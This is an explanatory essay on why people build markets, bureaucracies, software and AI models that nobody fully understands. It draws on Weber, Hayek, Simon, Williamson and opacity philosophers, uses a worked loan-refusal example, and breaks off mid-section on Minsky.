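# Why people build systems too complex to understand, and whether AI is different in kind

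## What it means to build something nobody understands

People depend on many systems that they made but cannot fully explain, such as markets, ministries, courts and computer networks. The people who run these systems mostly know only their own part. Artificial intelligence is a newer example. An automatic process produces modern AI models by fitting a program to data, and the engineers who run it often cannot say why the finished model gives one answer and not another. Some writers class these models with markets and bureaucracies, as human products too intricate for anyone to follow. Others think that their opacity, speed, goals or ability set them apart. Some people also find AI easier to examine than a society in some respects, since an engineer can measure what happens inside a model.

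Much of this disagreement depends on what counts as understanding. In his 1917 lecture *Science as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber gave the example of a streetcar. A passenger who is not a physicist has no idea how the car gets moving, and he does not need to know, because he can count on its behaviour and plan accordingly. Weber thought that modern people know far less about their tools than people in simpler societies know about theirs. They believe instead that anyone who wished to find out could do so at any time, because no mysterious forces are at work and people can in principle master everything by calculation.

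His other example is hard to reconcile with that belief. Weber bet that if there were economists in the hall, almost every one would have a different answer to why money buys things, sometimes more and sometimes less. A curious streetcar passenger can get a settled answer from a physicist, but if Weber was right, someone curious about money could not get one from an economist.

### Who does not understand

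"Nobody understands it" can therefore describe different situations. One way to tell them apart is to imagine everybody who knows anything about the system sitting in one room, with all the records and plenty of time to talk. A single person in the room could explain the streetcar, and only its users don't understand it. With other systems, no single person could give the explanation, but the group could piece it together. Knowledge that a group uses jointly, though no member has all of it, is called *distributed knowledge*. There may also be systems that even the whole group could not explain.

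During the French Revolution, Gaspard de Prony organised a large staff of human calculators to produce mathematical tables for the new decimal system. Each calculator needed to understand only one step, but a master mathematician could survey the entire process and check any step in it, as the philosopher Eric Schliesser notes in *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*. The project is therefore not a case of distributed knowledge, though it can look like one. The calculators were in the same position as the streetcar passenger. Schliesser contrasts them with Adam Smith's day-labourer, whose ordinary belongings depend on the work of so many people that their number "exceeds all computation". Somebody knows each step in making those belongings, but nobody oversees the whole process.

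The standard example of a system that people cannot understand even by pooling their knowledge is computer simulation. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, grants that large scientific projects already divide the work so that no one person understands all of it. He thinks simulations are different because most involve computations so fast and so numerous that no person or group can in practice reproduce or understand the process.

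Whether pooling knowledge works depends a good deal on how the parts of a system affect each other. An airliner is *complicated*. It has a huge number of parts, but specialists can study most of them separately and combine their findings. *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026) describes how crash investigators read the flight recorders, lay out the recovered pieces in a hangar and work backwards to the cause. Heavy traffic on a motorway is *complex*, because the outcome depends on interactions. A jam can form without an accident or a faulty car when one driver brakes a little, the driver behind brakes a little harder, and cars further back come to a stop. The jam would not appear in any one driver's truthful account of what he did. Humphreys makes a similar point about agent-based simulations, in which many simulated individuals follow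 simple rules and act on each other. Running the program produces patterns that would not appear otherwise, and researchers have to invent new descriptions to capture them.

There is no sharp line between systems that can be understood part by part and systems that can't. The parts of an airliner interact too, and some crashes come from a combination of faults that were harmless on their own. The useful test is whether studying the parts separately would answer the question at hand.

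### Opacity and where it comes from

Philosophers call this kind of ignorance *opacity*, and most of them start from Humphreys's definition. A process is opaque to a person at a given moment if the person does not then know every element of it that is "epistemically relevant", meaning relevant to knowing how the result came about. It is *essentially* opaque to that person if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all of those elements.

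A streetcar that is opaque to a passenger can become transparent to them after a course in electrical engineering. Weber believes the modern world is full of this ordinary opacity but has none of the essential kind. Humphreys disagrees about simulations, because he holds that human minds cannot examine and justify every element of such a computation.

The word "relevant" causes a problem for the definition, as Beisbart (2021) argues in *Opacity thought through*. If a climate simulation is divided into a few large steps, each giving the state of the model at some date, every step is clearly relevant, but scientists can know the results of those steps quite well. Dividing it into single additions produces more steps than anyone can know, but it is then doubtful that each one is relevant. Letting relevance depend on what a person happens to care about doesn't help, since a process would then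 become transparent to anyone who took no interest in it. Beisbart also asks whether knowing an element means knowing that it exists, what it does, or that its result is correct.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek had tried to repair the definition by treating a simulation as a justification, a long argument from starting conditions to result, which is opaque when nobody can check it by hand. The idea comes from a debate about the four-colour theorem in mathematics, whose proof needed a computer to check more than a thousand configurations. Beisbart finds this definition clearer but too narrow. He proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. A calculation that everyone agrees is correct can therefore still be opaque if nobody can make sense of it.

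A definition of opacity has to include purpose, despite the difficulty about people who do not care. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, points out that people differ in what they want from a model as well as in what they know, and that often no universal standard fixes which elements matter. He also takes up Florian Boge's distinction between failing to see how a model operates and failing to see what it represents. For Schliesser, opacity depends on whether the person responsible for a decision can survey the steps in a timely manner. Drawing on these accounts, we can call a process opaque to a person, for a purpose, when that person does not know the steps that bear on the purpose or cannot follow them in time.

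In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) argues that these definitions put too much weight on the person, because some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from the limits of any agent. He may be right about where that opacity comes from, but people who have to act on a result will still want to know what they themselves can find out, and for that they need a definition relative to the person.

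Opacity also has several causes, and Jenna Burrell named three in *How the machine "thinks"* (2016). A company or agency may keep a system secret. The people concerned may lack the training to understand what they are shown. Or the mathematics, which adjusts a very large number of quantities at once, may not match the scale and style of human reasoning. Somebody still understands the system in the first two cases, so only the third can make it opaque to everyone.

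In *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (June 2026), the law professor Ignacio Cofone argues that institutions often pass off secrecy as mismatch. His main case is nH Predict, a tool that a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used to forecast how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. A Senate investigation found that the insurer's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the tool was introduced. According to a lawsuit, fewer than one in five hundred patients appealed, but those who did won about nine in ten of their appeals. The company could have published all of these figures without revealing any code. Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the appeal results can't be used to estimate the error rate across all denials. Nor can one case establish that black boxes are "usually" a choice. But it does show that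 people can learn a good deal about how a system treats people without seeing its inner workings.

Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, leaves secrecy and lack of training aside and asks what a skilled person with full access can know about a program. She finds three levels:

- **The algorithm**, the general rule that turns inputs into outputs.
- **The code**, the way this particular program carries out the rule. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey computed the same function with two standard software packages, and the comparison exposed coding errors that the field had not noticed.
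- **The run**, what happened on one occasion, with this machine and these data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the memory of a telescope hanging from a balloon, and no amount of staring at the algorithm or the code would reveal it.

Understanding a system at one level does not bring understanding at another. On Creel's reading, Humphreys supposed that someone who could break a program into acceptable steps would thereby grasp its algorithm. Creel replies that anyone, given time, can trace a program line by line and still not see how the steps together produce the result. She also thinks he overstated the importance of speed. Even the simplest sum on a modern computer runs too fast to watch, but a programmer can read the log afterwards. The real obstacle is size, since checking a long enough run could take more than a lifetime. Whether speed matters again seems to depend on the purpose, because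 reading a log afterwards can explain a mistake but cannot prevent it.

### Understanding in principle and in detail

In "The Theory of Complex Phenomena" (1964), the economist Friedrich Hayek distinguished explaining the principle on which something works from predicting a particular event. His main example was the theory of evolution by natural selection, which explains how species come to fit their surroundings. It does not predict which species will exist in a million years, but it does rule out some events, such as horses suddenly giving birth to foals with wings. Hayek called this looser kind of forecast a "pattern prediction" and thought that economics could seldom offer more.

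*Understanding in principle* means knowing the general rules by which a system works without being able to explain or predict its particular outcomes. *Understanding in detail* means being able to say why the system produced a particular outcome. A traffic engineer who explains why full roads produce jams understands traffic in principle. She would need to understand it in detail to say why a jam formed at ten past eight by one particular exit. Weber used "in principle" to mean nearly the opposite. When he said that one can in principle master all things by calculation, he meant that anyone who takes the trouble can learn the details. Hayek thought the general principle is often all that anyone will learn.

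Hayek usually argued that the detail stays out of reach because nobody could ever gather all the facts that a full explanation needs. Scheall, in *Lesser degrees of explanation*, calls this the data problem and argues that Hayek's method implies a separate theory problem, in which people lack the theory itself rather than the facts to put into it. In economics the two problems usually occur together, but with a trained model one occurs without the other.

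### One refused loan, decided three ways

Suppose a woman asks her bank for a loan of 10,000 euros. She earns 2,400 a month and pays 900 a month on debts she already has. Last year she missed a payment, and in the spring she moved house. The bank refuses. (All the figures are invented.)

Suppose a clerk refused a woman's loan application. His manual tells him to refuse when debt payments exceed 35 per cent of income, but allows exceptions. Hers came to 37.5 per cent. Before she applied, the branch manager knew the manual and had a fair idea of how strict the clerk was. The manager therefore understood the decision in principle, and could have forecast that most such applicants would fail, though not that she would. On the day, the clerk knew what he had weighed, at least as it seemed to him, and she knew only the result. Afterwards someone can ask him for his reasons. He may answer that the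 ratio was too high and that her missed payments decided him against an exception. People's accounts of their own reasons may not be accurate, which also matters in any comparison of human decisions with a model's. His answer will also become less reliable with time, because after a few hundred more files he will be relying on whatever note he made.

A program could do the same job by applying the manual's rule without exceptions. It divides 900 by 2,400, gets 0.375, and refuses the woman because the result is above 0.35. The programmer knew in advance that anyone with her figures would fail, and he can tell her afterwards that she would have passed with monthly payments of 840 or less. A real bank might have four hundred such rules from a dozen departments. Perhaps no employee knows them all, so the knowledge is distributed. But as long as each rule works on its own, the program is merely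 complicated, and the log shows which rule caused the refusal. If the refusal is still opaque to her, the cause is secrecy or lack of training.

Even here, the explanation can lie in a particular run of the program. Suppose she now earns 2,700 a month, but the program read last year's salary. Her true ratio is 33.3 per cent, and she should have had the loan. The algorithm and the code are both fine, so only somebody who looks at the data used in that run will discover why the bank turned her down.

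A trained model works differently. Engineers gave a learning program the bank's records of past loans, and the program adjusted a large set of numbers until its estimates fitted the record of who had repaid. The model gives this applicant a 23 per cent risk of default, and the bank refuses her because it refuses everyone above 20 per cent. The bank's staff know which records they used, what kind of error the program was reducing, and how well the model does on loans it was not fitted to. If its estimates are sound on average, they can also expect about 230 in every thousand applicants with this score to default, which is what Hayek called a pattern prediction. They can run her file again and write down every multiplication, but they may still be unable to tell her why she got 23 per cent.

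A toy version shows how that can be. Let a stand for a missed payment and b for a recent move, each 1 if it happened and 0 if not, and suppose the model has come to compute

risk = 0.10 + 0.04a + 0.03b + 0.06ab

She has both the missed payment and the move, so her risk is 0.23. Without the missed payment it would be 0.13, and without the move 0.14, and the bank would have lent to her in either case. The missed payment adds 0.10 to her risk, but it would add only 0.04 for someone who had not moved, so it has no fixed contribution. This is easy to see with two inputs, but 300 inputs form 44,850 pairs and many more triples, and a large neural network does not store its pattern as a list of terms. This is the mismatch Burrell describes. Creel says that the engineers know the learning algorithm but not the algorithm it learned.

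The engineers and loan officers could all meet in the imaginary room and reproduce the refusal to the last decimal without being able to explain it. They have every number in the model on file but no theory of what the numbers do together. Small models are an exception because a person can read them. For large ones there are partial remedies such as LIME, a method Creel discusses, which fits a simple weighted sum to the model's answers. Fitted to files close to this woman's, it would give the missed payment a weight of roughly 0.10 and the move roughly 0.09. She could learn something true and useful from these weights about what would have helped, although the weighted sum is not the formula the model computes.

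Whether it is good enough depends on who is asking. The applicant wants to know what to change before she applies again. A regulator may want to know whether "moved recently" stands in for something the law forbids banks to consider, such as ethnic origin, and he can learn very little about that from the weights. He has the problem Greif takes from Boge, which is that he can't see what the model represents. The timing also differs from the other two cases. Nobody knew the reason for this refusal before she applied, because nobody had written the rule. Minutes later the bank had a complete record of the arithmetic, but finding the reason may take weeks of study, and the bank may never find it.

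If the bank used a general-purpose language model for the same job, it would also not know what the model had been trained to optimize when it produced a score. In a comment on Schliesser's essay, a reader named Jonathan who works in operations research observed that an ordinary machine-learning model is at least trained on the question its users put to it, by a measure of success that they can state. A language model is first trained to predict text. The AI company then tunes it towards goals that outsiders cannot see, and may change it again without telling customers. The bank could still test the model on old applications whose outcomes it knows.

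## How markets and bureaucracies use knowledge no single person holds

A bank can apply four hundred lending rules from a dozen departments without employing anyone who knows them all, which spares its staff a great deal of learning. Suppose a trade takes ten years to learn. A hundred people who all learn the same trade have ten years' worth of knowledge between them, while a hundred people in different trades have a thousand. They benefit from the difference only if they can work together without learning each other's trades. If each of them had to understand everything the group used, the group could again use only ten years' worth.

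This is the first reason people build systems they cannot understand. They still need a way to fit the separate pieces of work together, and markets and bureaucracies do this in different ways.

### The price of tin

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) gives the best-known account of how markets use scattered knowledge. Hayek was arguing against economists who wanted a central board to plan production. He granted that a board of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper makes his living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is standing idle this week. Such facts could reach a board only as statistics, which lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be what matters for a particular decision.

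Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should decide. But that man knows little about what people elsewhere need, and Hayek used the example of tin to argue that a price can make up for this. In the example, a new use for tin has appeared somewhere in the world, or a source of it has disappeared. Hayek gave no figures, but invented ones make the steps easier to follow.

Mines supply 100 tonnes of tin a month at 20 euros a kilo. Pewter makers buy 20 tonnes, canneries 30 and solder makers 50. Each trade knows what it could use instead of tin. The pewter makers would switch to another metal if tin cost more than 22 euros, and the canneries would switch to glass jars above 24. The solder makers would keep buying tin at prices up to 40 euros. Then a flood closes a mine that produced half the tin.

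1. The mine's customers hear about the flood. They go to other suppliers and offer more than 20 euros to get their orders filled.
2. Those suppliers find that they can charge everyone more. Their regular customers now face a higher price, though most have heard nothing about a flood.
3. Above 22 euros the pewter makers stop buying, and above 24 the canneries do too. The 50 tonnes that remain are enough for the solder makers, and the price settles at, say, 26.
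4. The canneries order glass, so glass becomes dearer and its other users economise. Hayek follows the effect on to the substitutes for tin and "the substitutes of these substitutes".

The local facts that went into this price were the three limits of 22, 24 and 40 euros. Each was known only inside one trade, and nobody had to report it. People just bought or stopped buying. The resulting price is a single number that leaves out the flood, where it happened and who gave up their tin. In this respect, a price is a *coarse-graining*, a summary that keeps some features of a complex thing and discards the rest.

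Suppose instead that the mine never flooded, but a battery maker found a use for 50 tonnes of tin a month and would pay up to 60 euros a kilo. The price could again settle at 26 euros, and the pewter makers and canneries would respond the same way. Hayek thought it very significant that the cause makes no difference to them, because they only need to know that somebody else now has a more profitable use for the tin. He called it a marvel that tens of thousands of people would use less of it when perhaps only a handful knew why.

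For some decisions, though, the cause does matter. A cannery considering a two-million-euro investment in machinery for glass jars would want to know whether the shortage will last. It should probably wait if engineers can pump out the mine by autumn, and probably convert if demand for the battery will continue, but today's price may be 26 in either case. Prices for later delivery can help, and large firms pay analysts to find out more. Hayek's claim therefore applies best to small adjustments that are easy to reverse, which he believed made up much more of economic life than economists realised. The price also leaves out harm to people who neither buy nor sell tin, such as villagers downstream of a mine.

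Hayek's example is a thought experiment, but the economist Vernon Smith came closer to a real test in classroom experiments published in 1962. He gave each buyer a private maximum price and each seller a private minimum, and let them call out offers. Prices soon settled near the level that someone who knew all these limits would have calculated. This supports the central step in Hayek's argument, though a classroom market has no disasters or expensive machinery. For a real economy, Hayek thought it "just conceptually possible" that a single mind with all the information could reach the same solution as the market.

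### Offices and summaries

Officials in a ministry cannot rely on prices for most of what they do, so they coordinate through instructions and reports. The American social scientist Herbert Simon explained why they need so many of them. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947) and later work, he argued that people try to choose sensibly but have limited information, attention and ability to calculate. He called this *bounded rationality*. Because of these limits, people look for an option that is good enough rather than comparing every one.

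A minister responsible for repairs to 9,000 school buildings would need 1,500 hours, or more than 37 working weeks, to give each building ten minutes. So the ministry divides the job among regional and district offices, and each office handles a problem small enough for its staff.

A school caretaker knows that rain comes through the gym roof near the fuse box when the wind is from the west. The head teacher has a form that offers "good", "fair" and "poor". She hesitates between the last two and ticks "poor". A district officer counts 14 poor roofs among his 60 schools, and the ministry adds up the districts. The minister reads that 21 per cent of school roofs are poor and that repairs would cost 80 million euros, and she can make a decision in an afternoon.

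In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Simon called what the head teacher did *uncertainty absorption*. It happens when someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence. The district officer can't see that she hesitated, and everyone above him learns only that the roof is poor.

The minister's decision then passes back down. She sets a budget, her staff write a rule that puts the largest schools first, and the district officer applies it. She never needs to hear about the fuse box, and the caretaker doesn't need to know about the national budget. As in the tin market, everyone acts on a summary of facts they don't know.

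But someone in the ministry decided what the summary would contain. If the form has no box for electrical danger, the ministry won't learn what the caretaker knows about it unless someone phones. The head teacher may also exaggerate by ticking "poor" because she knows that poor roofs bring in money, whereas a pewter maker who exaggerates his need for tin has to pay for the extra tin.

A ministry's decisions are easier to explain afterwards than a market's outcomes. If a parent asks why this roof had to wait, the caretaker, the head, the officer and the minister's staff could meet, go through the files and work out most of the answer. Nobody could call a similar meeting about tin because, according to Hayek, months of investigation would not identify all the participants.

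### How much of an instruction survives

Long chains of command have a cost of their own, and the American economist Oliver Williamson built a simple model of it. In the model, which comes from Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, each level of an organisation carries out a fraction *a* of what the level above intends. After two levels the surviving share is *a* times *a*, and after *n* levels it is

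share surviving = aⁿ

| Fraction each level carries out | After 3 levels | After 6 levels | After 10 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

Even if subordinates at each of six levels carry out nine-tenths of what their superiors want, only about 53 per cent of what the top level wanted gets done.

The model also suggests why firms do not grow forever. If each manager supervises ten people, adding a level of management multiplies the staff by roughly ten but the useful work by only nine. Each unit of output then needs about 11 per cent more labour. At some point, that extra labour costs the firm more than it gains from being larger.

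In his 2002 thesis, *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, Canbäck reported that no American business then had more than ten levels of hierarchy or more than a million employees. This fits the model, but it also fits many other explanations of why firms stop growing. Walmart and Amazon now each employ well over a million people, and a workforce of that size doesn't need many levels. If every manager has ten direct reports, the sixth level below the top contains a million people.

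Williamson's model uses the same fraction at every level and for every kind of instruction, but a study of 215 departments gives reason to doubt that. *Transmission Control Through Organizational Hierarchy* uses 2,363 questionnaires to compare how far two styles of supervision carry from one level to the next. When managers controlled outputs, meaning the results that people produced, the control passed through three levels with relatively little loss. When they controlled behaviour, meaning how people went about the work, there was almost no consistency between levels. Further analysis suggested that local conditions determined this second kind of control. If so, managers at each level largely start afresh, whereas in Williamson's model control would fade gradually on its way down.

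Another omission is repair, which real organisations attempt through auditors, surprise inspections and complaints. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* used Williamson's model to simulate hierarchies of 3 to 11 levels, and examined mentoring, closer ties between superiors and subordinates, and a second chain of command alongside the first. Simple arithmetic shows why a second chain could help. If each chain loses 47 per cent of what the top intends, and the losses are independent, both will lose the same item only about 22 per cent of the time, so about 78 per cent gets through. In practice, the two chains may contradict each other.

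In the model, every departure from an instruction is also a loss. Suppose the district officer hears about the fuse box and moves a small school to the top of the list. He has broken the rule about large schools, but the minister would probably approve. Hayek wanted to leave decisions to people on the spot because they know things their superiors don't. Some of the missing 47 per cent may therefore come from people acting on local knowledge.

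### Why people seldom notice how little they know

Although people depend on all this knowledge that others hold, they mostly don't feel ignorant. Psychologists have found some of the reasons by asking people about things much simpler than markets.

In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood the workings of 48 items, including zips and can openers. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated all 48 items. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They re-rated their original understanding after each of these stages, according to Ylikoski's *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (2009). The ratings fell sharply,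 and participants were often shocked at how little they knew. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

The ratings had already fallen when people had seen only their own attempts to explain, though part of the drop could come from comparing their knowledge with an expert's. The participants judged their knowledge of capital cities, film plots and recipes much more accurately, so they were not simply overconfident about everything.

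Even a machine whose parts are all visible can produce the illusion. The psychologist Rebecca Lawson asked people to pick the correct drawing of a bicycle. Some of the wrong drawings showed the chain running round both wheels, which would make steering impossible. NPR Illinois (2015) reports that more than a quarter of participants chose wrongly in one of her studies and 43 per cent in another. People who knew more about bicycles did better but still made mistakes.

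Ylikoski sets out several reasons Rozenblit and Keil suggested for why people overestimate their understanding. People can see how the parts of an object in front of them connect, and mistake this for knowledge they carry in their heads. Someone who learns that the brakes stop a car may feel that he understands brakes. People also find it hard to tell when an explanation is complete, and they so seldom have to give one that they rarely find out they can't. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes a related confusion in language. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, and may come away thinking he has learned about the mechanism.

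A cannery's buyer can make all of these mistakes about tin and still do well, because he sees the price and knows what to do when it rises. His work doesn't require him to explain where the price came from.

Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb tested whether other people's knowledge adds to the illusion. They described invented phenomena, such as a rock that glows by itself or a rain of helium, without explaining them. They told some people that scientists understood the phenomenon and others that scientists did not. The 69 participants in the first experiment rated their own understanding at 2.42 out of 7 when told that scientists understood it and 1.79 when told that scientists didn't, according to Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016).

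In the second experiment, with 106 people, the scientists sometimes understood but had to keep the explanation secret. The average rating was 1.93 when the scientists understood and could share the explanation, 1.77 when they had to keep it secret, and 1.63 when they did not understand. Sloman and Rabb conclude in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* that the effect depends on people having, or appearing to have, access to the explanation. This may be why easy access to information can mislead people. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may count as their own knowledge whatever they could get from a search engine or an AI.

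The third experiment, with 244 people, tested whether participants were only trying not to look stupid, or were rating how easy the thing was to understand. Describing the thing as easy or hard did not change the effect. In the fourth, Sloman and Rabb reminded 257 people that a description is not an explanation. The gap remained but was small, at 2.10 against 1.90.

These experiments had no group that heard nothing about the scientists, so they couldn't show whether the scientists' understanding raised the ratings or their lack of it lowered them. Fullerton, Sloman and Chan (2020), in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, added such a group when they repeated the test with students in China. Among the 213 participants in the main analysis, the average rating was 2.88 when experts understood, 2.78 when the text did not say whether they did, and 2.60 when they did not. Only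 the difference between 2.78 and 2.60 was statistically significant. So people may start out with an unearned sense of understanding and lose some of it when they hear that experts don't understand either.

Either way the effect is modest, and these participants knew they understood very little. The effect probably explains less of people's everyday confidence than the fact that nobody asks them for explanations. But the Chinese experiment also included invented economic phenomena, and the result was similar. *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion* argues that the mere existence of knowledgeable economists leads many other people to believe they understand the economy too.

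Relying on others in this way is usually sensible. Keil, Stein and colleagues (2008), in *Discerning the Division of Cognitive Labor*, say adults have a strong sense of who knows what and use it to find the right expert. Keil (2012), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, thinks science succeeds because scientists learn to draw on other people's understanding. The habit misleads people when no expert has the explanation either, as may be true of the price of tin.

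### What people did design

Hayek also said that people fail to appreciate the price system partly because it was "not the product of human design" and man had "stumbled upon it without understanding it". If people had invented it on purpose, he thought, they would have celebrated it as one of the great triumphs of the human mind.

As a claim about markets in general this is too strong, because officials tried to steer the price of tin by design for nearly thirty years. From 1956 the International Tin Council, which represented governments of producing and consuming countries, tried to hold the price within an agreed range by buying tin when it was cheap and selling when it was expensive. Supporting the price encouraged mines in countries outside the agreement, such as Brazil, and gave can makers another reason to move to aluminium, so the council had to buy more and more. In October 1985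 it ran out of money, and the London Metal Exchange stopped trading in tin. But the way it failed also supports Hayek, who had warned that prices do their job less well as they become more rigid.

Hayek's claim is easier to defend if it concerns only the pattern that results when thousands of people respond to each other and to the rules, because people plainly did design many of the rules. Central banks are the hardest case for him, since a committee deliberately sets one of the most important prices in the economy, the short-term interest rate. But although Congress designed the American central bank, the Federal Reserve, in 1913, officials discovered one of its main policy tools, buying and selling bonds, by accident. Its founders expected the regional Reserve Banks to work mainly by lending to commercial banks. In the early 1920s some of these Reserve Banks bought government bonds for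 the income, and officials noticed that the purchases made credit easier to get.

Venetian merchants were already using double-entry bookkeeping when the Italian friar Luca Pacioli published his account of it in 1494. Today official boards write the accounting rules, and companies respond to them. Under one of the tests in an American standard of 1976, a company had to show a lease as a debt if the payments were worth at least 90 per cent of the leased asset's value. Many companies arranged their leases to come in just below that threshold, a result nobody had planned for. The rule-makers issued a replacement standard in 2016.

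People also deliberately wrote administrative law, which governs how public agencies make decisions. The American Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires most agencies that make a rule to publish a proposal, consider public comments, and issue a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. Judges later expected agencies to answer every serious objection, so agencies wrote longer statements to protect their rules in court. The statement for a major rule can now run to hundreds of pages.

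## How software, networks and laws outgrow their builders

Agencies lengthened the "concise general statement" a little at a time until it ran to hundreds of pages. No official decided on that length, but the agencies' lawyers could have given a reason for every addition. Many computer programs have grown in the same way. When a programmer finished a payroll program, he could often explain all of it, and people lost that understanding as the program grew. The market for tin is different because nobody could ever explain the whole of it.

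In *Overcomplicated* (2016), the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman gives three reasons why people stop understanding the systems they build. The first is *accretion*, in which people add new parts and patches to old ones, which they rarely remove. The second is interconnection, because people link systems that used to work separately. The third is rare cases that the original design did not cover and that need their own rules. Complicating a system in any of these ways may be a mistake, or it may be a reasonable tradeoff for what the system does.

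### Old parts that nobody removes

Microsoft Excel accepts 29 February 1900 as a date, though 1900 was not a leap year. The error comes from an older spreadsheet program, Lotus 1-2-3, whose programmers treated 1900 as a leap year because this simplified the calculation and almost never caused harm. Microsoft copied the error so that customers could bring over their Lotus files. Excel stores each date as a number of days from the start of 1900, so correcting the count now would shift almost every date in existing spreadsheets by one day. For that reason, Microsoft has not fixed it.

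A new programmer who didn't know about Lotus would probably take this code for a mistake and want to fix it. Each decision behind it made sense, but nobody could work out the reasons from the calendar.

The computer scientist Meir Lehman thought that growth of this kind was close to unavoidable. He and Laszlo Belady had followed an IBM operating system, OS/360, through successive releases, and in 1980 Lehman set out five "laws of software evolution". The first is that a program in use must keep changing or become steadily less useful. The second is that its complexity rises as people change it, unless somebody does extra work to hold it down. Lehman had in mind programs that are part of some activity in the world. Programmers have to keep updating a payroll program as tax rates change, whereas they can finish a program that computes square roots.

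Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of OS/360, reported some of the evidence in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). The number of modules, or separate pieces of the program, rose by about the same amount with each release, but the number that programmers had to alter rose exponentially. Brooks also put the chance that repairing one defect would introduce another at between 20 and 50 per cent. If that chance is *p*, and every new defect needs a repair that carries the same risk, the average number of repairs for each original defect is

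1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1/(1 − p)

This comes to 1.25 repairs when *p* is 20 per cent and 2 when it is 50 per cent. If *p* rose to 90 per cent as the program aged, this would come to 10 repairs, nine of them for damage caused by earlier repairs.

A program's size alone is a poor measure of how much understanding of it people have lost. In 2000 Michael Godfrey and Qiang Tu examined 96 versions of the core of the Linux operating system and found it growing faster and faster, although Lehman's work had led people to expect that growth would slow. Much of the new code consisted of drivers, each of which operates one kind of device, such as a printer or a network card. One driver seldom affects another, so programmers can add many of them without making the rest much harder to understand.

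Time may matter more. In 1976 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), titled a chapter of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* "Incomprehensible Programs". According to Eurozine's account of the chapter, teams build the largest systems over many years, and most of the original programmers have left by the time people start to use them. Nobody then knows the rules behind such a system's decisions. Weizenbaum concluded that these systems can only grow, because nobody dares to make a substantial change that might stop one working for good.

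That conclusion follows more easily if Lehman is also right. The world keeps changing, so people have to adapt the program. They are afraid to touch the existing code, but they can still add new code beside it.

In a later interview, Weizenbaum said that large systems are a consequence of their history, and that the history is no longer available. One of his examples was Globus, a world economy simulation with about ten thousand lines of code. According to Eurozine, the average iPhone app in 2013 was roughly five times as long. The history of a machine can be lost too. Scotland's largest telescope, at St Andrews, is more than fifty years old, and its operation largely depends on one retired computer scientist who taught himself the successive layers of its technology in his spare time. Written records of the modifications exist only in scattered fragments.

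Better records would help, but people do not keep them. Rosenberg (1980), in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a master's thesis that Weizenbaum supervised, traced much of this to how companies manage programmers. They reward people for getting a system to run by the deadline and treat careful documentation as a luxury. Psychology also plays a part, because a programmer who has just had the satisfaction of tracking down a difficult fault finds it tedious to reorganise the program to reflect what he has learned, so he patches it.

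Keeping old behaviour because customers rely on it, as Microsoft did, is usually worth the added complexity. Skipping documentation is harder to defend. It may well save work for the people who skip it, but they have often moved to another project by the time someone else needs the documentation.

### What the parts do to each other

Suppose a program has ten parts, and any two of them might affect each other. Each part could affect nine others, which makes 90, but that counts every pair twice, so there are 45 pairs. For *n* parts the number is

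pairs = n(n − 1)/2

A program with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts. It has 100 times as many parts as a program with 10, but 11,100 times as many pairs. Spending one minute on each pair would take a person more than four working years. A programmer might add another part in an afternoon, which would create another 1,000 pairs.

The formula gives an upper limit on how many pairs of parts can interact. Most pairs won't, and engineers divide programs into modules largely to keep it that way. But somebody still has to know which pairs matter, and the formula leaves out effects that need three parts at once or depend on the order of events.

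Marvin Minsky, an artificial intelligence researcher at MIT, gave an early description of what such effects do to a programmer's understanding. His *Why Programming Is a Good Medium* (1967) argued against the popular belief that computers can do only what people program them to do. One of his examples was a program by Bertram Raphael that answered questions using facts people had typed in. The word "has" was ambiguous, since it means one thing in "the bicycle has a chain" and another in "John has a chain". Raphael made the program choose a meaning by searching the facts it already held. If it had a record of chains only as parts of things, it interpreted "has" as "has as a part", and if only as possessions, as "owns". If it had both, it checked whether the new subject belonged with the earlier owner or with the earlier object.

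Suppose a user has typed that a chain is part of a bicycle, that John and Dick are people, and that John owns a chain. If the user then types that Dick has a chain, the program correctly records that Dick owns one, because Dick is a person, as John is. But if the user types the sentence about Dick before the one about John, the program records the chain as a part of Dick, even though the rules and facts are the same.

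A large program may contain many procedures, each able to call on the others for help. Minsky compared them to courts of law that can appeal to one another, and thought that programmers past the beginner's level were writing for "little societies" of procedures. These programmers set out the principles but can rarely foresee all the ways the procedures will interact.

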